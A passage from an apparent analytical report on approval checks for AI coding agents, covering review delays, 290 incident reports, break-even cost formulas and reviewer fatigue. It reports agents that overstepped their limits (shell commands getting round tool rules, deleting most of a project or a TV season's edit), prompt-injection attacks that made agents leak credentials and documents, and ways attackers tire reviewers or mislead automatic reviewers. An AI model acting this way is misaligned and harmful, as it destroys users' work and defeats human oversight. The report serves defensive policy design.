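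The new estimate for resolved issues is higher than the largest plausible increase given in the August version. Agents may therefore have begun to increase finished work, but by much less than they increase code. IT Brew reports a similar gap in a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Researchers from MIT and the Wharton School found that agents working alongside a developer raised pull requests by 65% but software releases by only 20%.

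In the November figures, resolved issues rose about 38% as much as pull requests did. If the same ratio held for auto mode users, Anthropic's figure of 25% more pull requests would mean roughly 10% more finished tasks. That is only a rough guide, because Chen and Stratton measured what happened when agents arrived, not when a guardrail changed.

Chen and Stratton identify code review as the main obstacle. Woodruff reports that, in the November revision, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so reviewers may be catching the extra faults before release. But the data do not cover outages or other incidents, or harm that an agent does before anyone submits the code.

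### Did new approval rules slow the work down?

One of the study's 21 interviews suggests another reason for slow reviews. An engineer said that AI-written commits (saved code changes) had caused outages, and that the company then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), a machine-written summary of the August version, adds that the only person who could approve changes on the engineer's project looked at them about once a week. That wait could easily cancel the time an agent saves. The accounts of the interview give no review times or outage counts from before and after the rule, so they can't show how much the rule delayed work or how many outages it prevented.

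If many firms added such approval rules, Chen and Stratton's method would count the delay as an effect of agents. In a sense it is one, since the firms would not have needed the rules without agents. But the combined figure doesn't show a manager whether the agents or the rules are slowing the work.

Approval rules probably explain only part of the delay. Pipeline Mag reports a 49% increase in average review time in the August version. If one firm in ten introduced a senior-approval rule that doubled its review time, those rules would account for about 10 of the 49 percentage points. About half the firms would need such a rule to account for the whole increase.

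The delays also suggest that something else changed. A rule that only adds a signature should make code wait longer without making the review itself much longer. In the November revision, however, active review time rose by 58.5%, almost as much as waiting time, which rose by 59.9%. In the August version, the share of pull requests sent back for changes nearly doubled from 13%, although the requests had not become larger. Either worse drafts or senior reviewers with higher standards would explain this well.

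*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report in which four in five organisations had experienced outages caused by AI code. Many firms therefore had a reason to add approvals, though they may not have wanted to. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Only 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, while 47% said it relied on agents to review code those agents had written. Strict approval by senior engineers doesn't seem to be the norm, but the survey covered review standards in general, not that specific rule.

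Firms could settle the question with records they already have. A firm that began requiring senior approval on a known date could check whether review times jumped then or had been rising since it adopted AI agents. If the rule covers only AI-generated code, the firm could also compare review times for that code with those for code people wrote. It would also need to count outages over the same months to see whether the rule reduced them, since review times measure only the delay.

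### What 290 incident reports add

Productivity records rarely show what an agent destroyed or how. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report software problems, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers removed duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

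Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. Among the incidents and attacks with a known outcome, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were at least partly unrecoverable. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. These details can help researchers decide which actions to plant in a study and how long to record repairs. Where the reports showed when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% found out later, and 8% remained unaware. Logs that depend on user complaints would miss that last group.

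The reports also show how guardrails fail. In 77 cases, the agent used a shell command to do something that the rules for its built-in tools did not allow or cover. In 31, an approval prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing `python3 setup.py` but not the script's contents. Friction contributed to some of the damage. One Cursor user turned off the editor's protection against deletions so the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

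None of this gives a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from or how many similar incidents went unreported. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a lost paragraph. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but these counts don't show which is more dangerous. If Claude Code had 20 million sessions and Codex 10 million, Claude Code would have fewer reports per session. A tool will also appear more often if its users complain on GitHub rather than to a private help desk.

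The reports and Anthropic's usage data can't be combined to show how much risk bypassing checks adds. Automatic approval of every action played a part in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%, and 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with checks bypassed. These percentages are similar, but the reports cover 13 tools over two years, and some describe flaws that no user had yet encountered. Developers may also bypass checks mainly in disposable environments, where an accident isn't worth reporting. To compare the risks, researchers would need the number of incidents and sessions for the same tool, period and kind of work.

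Zhong and colleagues used the reports to design a new guardrail, a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it (99%) and needed less input from the user. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject it before it became permanent.

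## What can these measurements say about the right level of friction?

Measurements can show how much a check reduces productivity and how often it prevents harm. Choosing the right level of friction also requires judging how much that harm matters, which can't be determined from logs.

### The break-even rule

A check takes time whenever it runs, but it helps only if the action is harmful and the reviewer stops it. On average, it pays for itself if

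p·c·L > a + (1 − p)·f·b.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the action is harmful |
| c | Catch rate |
| L | Loss prevented by stopping a harmful action |
| a | Cost of the attention that one check takes |
| f | False-block rate |
| b | Cost of one false block |

L can be smaller than the damage the action would have done because, as Salerno and colleagues note, agents look for another route after a refusal, and that route may do the same harm.

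Suppose for now that there are no false blocks. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, a 5-second check costs $0.14. If 1 action in 5,000 is harmful, developers spend about $694 worth of time on checks for each harmful action they see. If they catch 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the checks break even when a harmful action costs about $5,100 on average. If they catch 90%, the checks break even at about $770.

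Checking only the riskier actions lowers the break-even loss much further. In the OpenAI snapshot described earlier, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the automatic reviewer denied seven. If those seven were the only harmful ones, having a person check just the 720 would break even at a loss of about $105 per harmful action, even if the person caught only 13.6% of them.

False blocks and slower reading raise the threshold. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both for four prompt designs. Eighty volunteers each ruled on 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. The last column of the table below applies the break-even rule to their results, assuming that 1 request in 5,000 is harmful and that each false block takes a minute to sort out.

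| What the prompt showed | Median time | Catch rate | Harmless requests refused | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 45.0% | 8.3% | $6,600 |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 56.7% | 10.0% | $7,200 |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 38.6 s | 67.5% | 12.5% | $9,500 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 33.2 s | 75.8% | 14.2% | $7,600 |

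On these figures, no prompt is worth its cost if the average loss is below $6,600, which is the break-even loss for the short description and the lowest of any prompt. The short description is best from there to about $9,200. Above that, the consequence display is best, because it catches 31 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the short description for another $0.57 per request.

Those thresholds are rough. Each design had only 20 participants, and the difference in catch rate between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half the requests were malicious, which probably made people far more alert than they would be at work.

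### When more prompts stop less harm

Applied to many similar actions, the break-even rule gives an all-or-nothing answer: check every one or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason to settle in between, which is that unreviewed errors can build on one another. If u is the share of actions that nobody reviews, the average cost per action is

T(u) = r·(1 − u) + h·u·(1 + β·u),

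where r is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β is how strongly errors compound. With β at zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything if h exceeds r and nothing otherwise. With β at 1.5 and h at 0.3 times r, it is to review about 22% of actions. These values are only illustrative, and the formula assumes that reviewers catch everything no matter how many requests they see.

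Reviewers probably pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. The table below shows how this could affect the total harm stopped. It simplifies Anthropic's result to a catch rate of 17% for the first 50 prompts in a session and 5% after that, and it treats harmful actions as spread evenly through the session. The numbers in the second column are invented, and they rise slowly because a sensible team puts prompts on its riskiest actions first.

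| Prompts per session | Harmful actions that trigger a prompt, out of 100 | Average catch rate | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 17% | 8.5 |
| 50 | 70 | 17% | 11.9 |
| 100 | 90 | 11% | 9.9 |
| 200 | 100 | 8% | 8.0 |

When the number of prompts rises from 50 to 100, the developer sees 20 more harmful actions but stops two fewer in total. With 200 prompts, the developer stops slightly fewer than with 20 and spends ten times as long answering prompts.

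Only the catch rates have been measured, and only at two broad points, early in a session and after 50 prompts. Nobody has published how the rates change between those points, or how many more harmful actions each added prompt covers. The drop in the catch rate may also reflect which testers got through 50 prompts, in which case extra prompts would waste time but not reduce the amount of harm stopped.

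Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a full curve using 125 hand-labelled agent actions. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a fixed number of requests. After that, its reliability falls by 2 percentage points per request until it reaches 20%.

| Requests before attention fades | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
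|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumption that attention fades, so it isn't evidence that real reviewers behave this way. Two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. Anthropic's testers also started at about 17%, below the simulated reviewer's worst level, so they had much less attention to lose.

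### What averages leave out

Averages are a poor guide to rare, very large losses because most samples contain none. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that in April 2026 the founder of the software company PocketOS saw three months of customer data disappear in nine seconds. The founder blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, while many people online blamed the founder.

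Suppose 999 of every 1,000 harmful actions cost $100 each and the other costs $10 million. The average loss is then about $10,100, enough to justify the 5-second checks in the earlier example. But a team that has recorded 300 harmful actions has a 74% chance of having seen only $100 losses. In that case, it would conclude that the checks cost about 50 times as much as they save.

The people who answer the prompts may also bear only part of the loss. If a harmful action costs the developer's company $4,000 and its customers $16,000, the company will see a loss below the $5,100 threshold and drop the check. The check is still worth its cost because the total loss is $20,000. A study that records only the team's time and errors will miss the customers' share.

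Attackers adapt, so the chance of harm isn't fixed. Anthropic reports that attacks with hidden instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition alone could explain that rise, since 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would produce at least one success about 10% of the time. The single-attempt rate therefore greatly understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

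Attackers can also wear reviewers down. In one of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides a malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If the tool requests approval for 88% of routine actions, the tired reviewer approves the malicious one 40% of the time. If it requests approval for only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions.

Finally, no measurement determines how much weight to give irreversible damage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that erased months of work on a finished season. The agent wasn't doing a programming task, but a coding agent with the same access could do the same damage. The hours needed to remake the season are one estimate of the loss, but they leave out the missed release and anything that can't be recreated.

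The best policy can depend on how heavily wrong approvals are weighted against needless questions. Turan counted approving a command that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as asking a needless question, and with that weighting, the best policy was to ask about almost everything. A lower ratio would allow more automation. A team that doesn't want to assign a weight to permanent loss can instead set a maximum acceptable chance of it per year and choose the setting with the least friction that stays below that limit.

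### Same measurements, different settings

Suppose two companies both find that a prompt takes 5 seconds, people catch 13.6% of harmful actions, and 1 action in 5,000 is harmful. One company is building a prototype with nightly backups and no customer data, so a harmful action costs it $500 on average. The other runs payroll for hospitals, where the average is $50,000. Each prompt costs either company $0.14 in time, but it saves the prototype company an average of about one cent and the payroll company $1.36. The prototype company should therefore drop the prompts, while the payroll company should keep them unless it has a better check.

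Companies facing the same loss can also rightly spend different amounts to prevent it. A 1-in-1,000 chance per year of losing $2 million costs $2,000 a year on average. A large company could absorb the loss, so it has little reason to spend more than $2,000 a year on prevention. A ten-person company that would go bankrupt might reasonably spend $10,000 a year, for the same reason people buy insurance.

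Companies may not agree on which actions are harmful. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Human reviewers may disagree more or less than that, but two companies with identical logs could still report different harm rates without either making a mistake.

### Automating routine approvals

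Human checks add very little protection once a good automatic reviewer is in place. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only 6 of 1,053 dangerous commands that the reviewer would have allowed. If 1 action in 5,000 is harmful, a 5-second human check on top of the reviewer would be worth the money only if the average loss exceeded about $120,000. In the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer stopped the user three times in place of 720 prompts, which saves about an hour if each prompt takes 5 seconds.

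The main objection to an automatic reviewer is that if it misreads a certain kind of request, it may do so in every session, whereas one careless developer usually affects one project. An attacker who finds such a mistake can use it against many companies. Trębacz and colleagues say that their own testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

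Still, the case for automation is strong for routine actions, because even repeated mistakes do limited damage and people catch few of them.

### Keeping people on high-stakes changes

A careful review is cheap compared with what a bad change to a production database can cost. A two-minute review takes $3.33 of a developer's time. If 1 in 200 production database changes is harmful and the average loss from a harmful change is $100,000, the review pays for itself by catching 1% of the harmful changes. If an automatic reviewer has already stopped 89% of them, the developer needs to catch about 6% of the rest to cover the cost of the review.

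*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this approach. It calls for matching human involvement in decisions to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, since people can't approve every step. Similarly, 65% of developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

It is hard to recognise which changes are high-stakes. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so a rule that flags risky commands would probably miss the violation. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, participants shown the full log and those shown the consequence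 display each approved 7 of 30 harmful requests. A policy that requires human review only for high-stakes changes therefore also needs a way to track where data came from.

### Relying on containment and reversibility

Sandboxes, backups and limited credentials reduce the loss from a mistake, so they help even when nobody is paying attention. If a backup lets a team undo 95% of a $6,000 loss, the remaining $300 loss is far too small to justify a 5-second prompt in the earlier example.

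Containment also works when the user has been fooled. In a security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. An approval prompt or a reviewer that looks at the user's intent offers little protection, because the user appears to want the action. Blocking the network connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the leak.

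Even a contained agent needs some access to be useful, and attackers can misuse that access. Anthropic's Cowork product ran in a virtual machine that could reach only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. A malicious file told the agent to upload the user's documents there with the attacker's key, so they went to the attacker's account. Backups can't make leaked documents secret again. Teams should therefore rely first on containment for damage they can reverse, but they still need to check actions that send data out or change live systems.

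### Letting developers set their own limits

Developers know their projects and how much an interruption disrupts them, so a single company-wide setting will suit some of them badly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%.

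Those figures can also support the opposite conclusion. If risk depends mainly on what the agent is doing, autonomy should vary more with the activity than with the person. Developers who give agents more freedom don't appear to add safeguards, and their colleagues may have to deal with the consequences when something goes wrong.

Yan's study, whose participants did not work in software, gives further reason for doubt. The people who wrote their own rules mostly chose to be asked first, and 33 of the 35 later approved at least one unauthorised action. The outcomes matched their earlier stated preferences no better than an automatic reviewer's did. A reasonable compromise is to let developers choose freely for work that affects only themselves, and to let them tighten but not loosen the limits on shared systems.

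### Turning measurements into a policy

A team can combine these approaches by applying the break-even rule to each type of action. The figures below are invented. The fourth column is $0.14 divided by the expected loss per action.

| Type of action | Chance of harm | Average loss | Lowest catch rate at which a 5-second prompt pays | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests in a sandbox | 1 in 50,000 | $100 | Never pays | Allow |
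| Installing a new package | 1 in 5,000 | $2,000 | 35% | Automatic reviewer |
| Deleting a branch on a shared server | 1 in 500 | $2,000 | 3.5% | Automatic reviewer that asks if the request is vague |
| Changing a production database | 1 in 200 | $100,000 | 0.03% | Backup, automatic reviewer, then a person |

Prompting for every new package would cost more than it saves if people catch 13.6% of harmful ones. An automatic reviewer with an 89% catch rate would save about $0.36 per package, and a 3-second wait costs at most $0.08. For branch deletions, a prompt is better than no check, but the reviewer catches more. To be worth adding, a routine prompt would have to catch about a third of what the reviewer misses, so the team asks questions only when a request is vague.

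Codex users can already combine the tool's sandbox and automatic reviewer with approvals that last for one action or the rest of a session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

If a person reviews an action, the prompt should show the evidence before the automatic reviewer's verdict. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

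A team can estimate its own catch rate by planting dangerous-looking requests that never run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this, along with tracking how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they overrule the agent. About 100 planted requests are enough to estimate the catch rate to within 10 percentage points.

The team should report a range for every estimate and check whether the decision changes within it. Suppose the chance of harm from a new package is between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 1,000. At the high end, a 5-second prompt is worth the time if people catch at least 7% of the harmful packages. At the low end, it isn't worth the time even if they catch them all. At a 13.6% catch rate, the team can't tell from the data whether to prompt, and it should say so.

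Timing the prompts more precisely wouldn't help much. The time per prompt might be wrong by a factor of two or three, while the chance of harm and the size of the loss could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Extra effort is usually better spent on labelling a sample of actions and asking each system's owners what losing it would cost.

### When to measure again

A team should repeat the measurements when it changes the agent's model, the agent's access or the automatic reviewer, and after any serious incident. A better model doesn't necessarily lower the risk. Anthropic writes that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of failure, but that the potential damage grows as agents gain capabilities and access. If failures become half as likely but the average loss triples, the expected loss rises by 50%.

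A new model may also ask for help at a different point. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. In theory, a model should ask a person when its chance of being right falls below 1 minus the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. GPT-5-mini tended to ask when its chance of being right was below about 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was below about 91%. Neither model is current, but the gap between two models from the same family is a reason not to assume that an upgrade will leave the number of questions unchanged. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as asking, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct decisions about when to ask rose from 64.7% to 87.1%.

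People's behaviour changes even if the software doesn't, so the team also needs to repeat the tests on a regular schedule. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents' code may have improved. A team that sees the same trend in its approvals can test its reviewers with planted requests. If the reviewers still catch as many as before, declining attention is unlikely to be the cause.

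A few months without reported harm is not enough evidence to relax a check. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 action in 50,000 is harmful, a team needs about 150,000 actions, none of them harmful. Twenty developers whose agents each make 500 tool calls a day would produce that many in three weeks, but labelling them at 5 seconds each would take over 200 hours and cost about $21,000. Most teams will have to label a smaller sample and accept a wider confidence interval. They can still decide in advance which result would change the setting, so that they don't drop a check just because no one reported harm that quarter.
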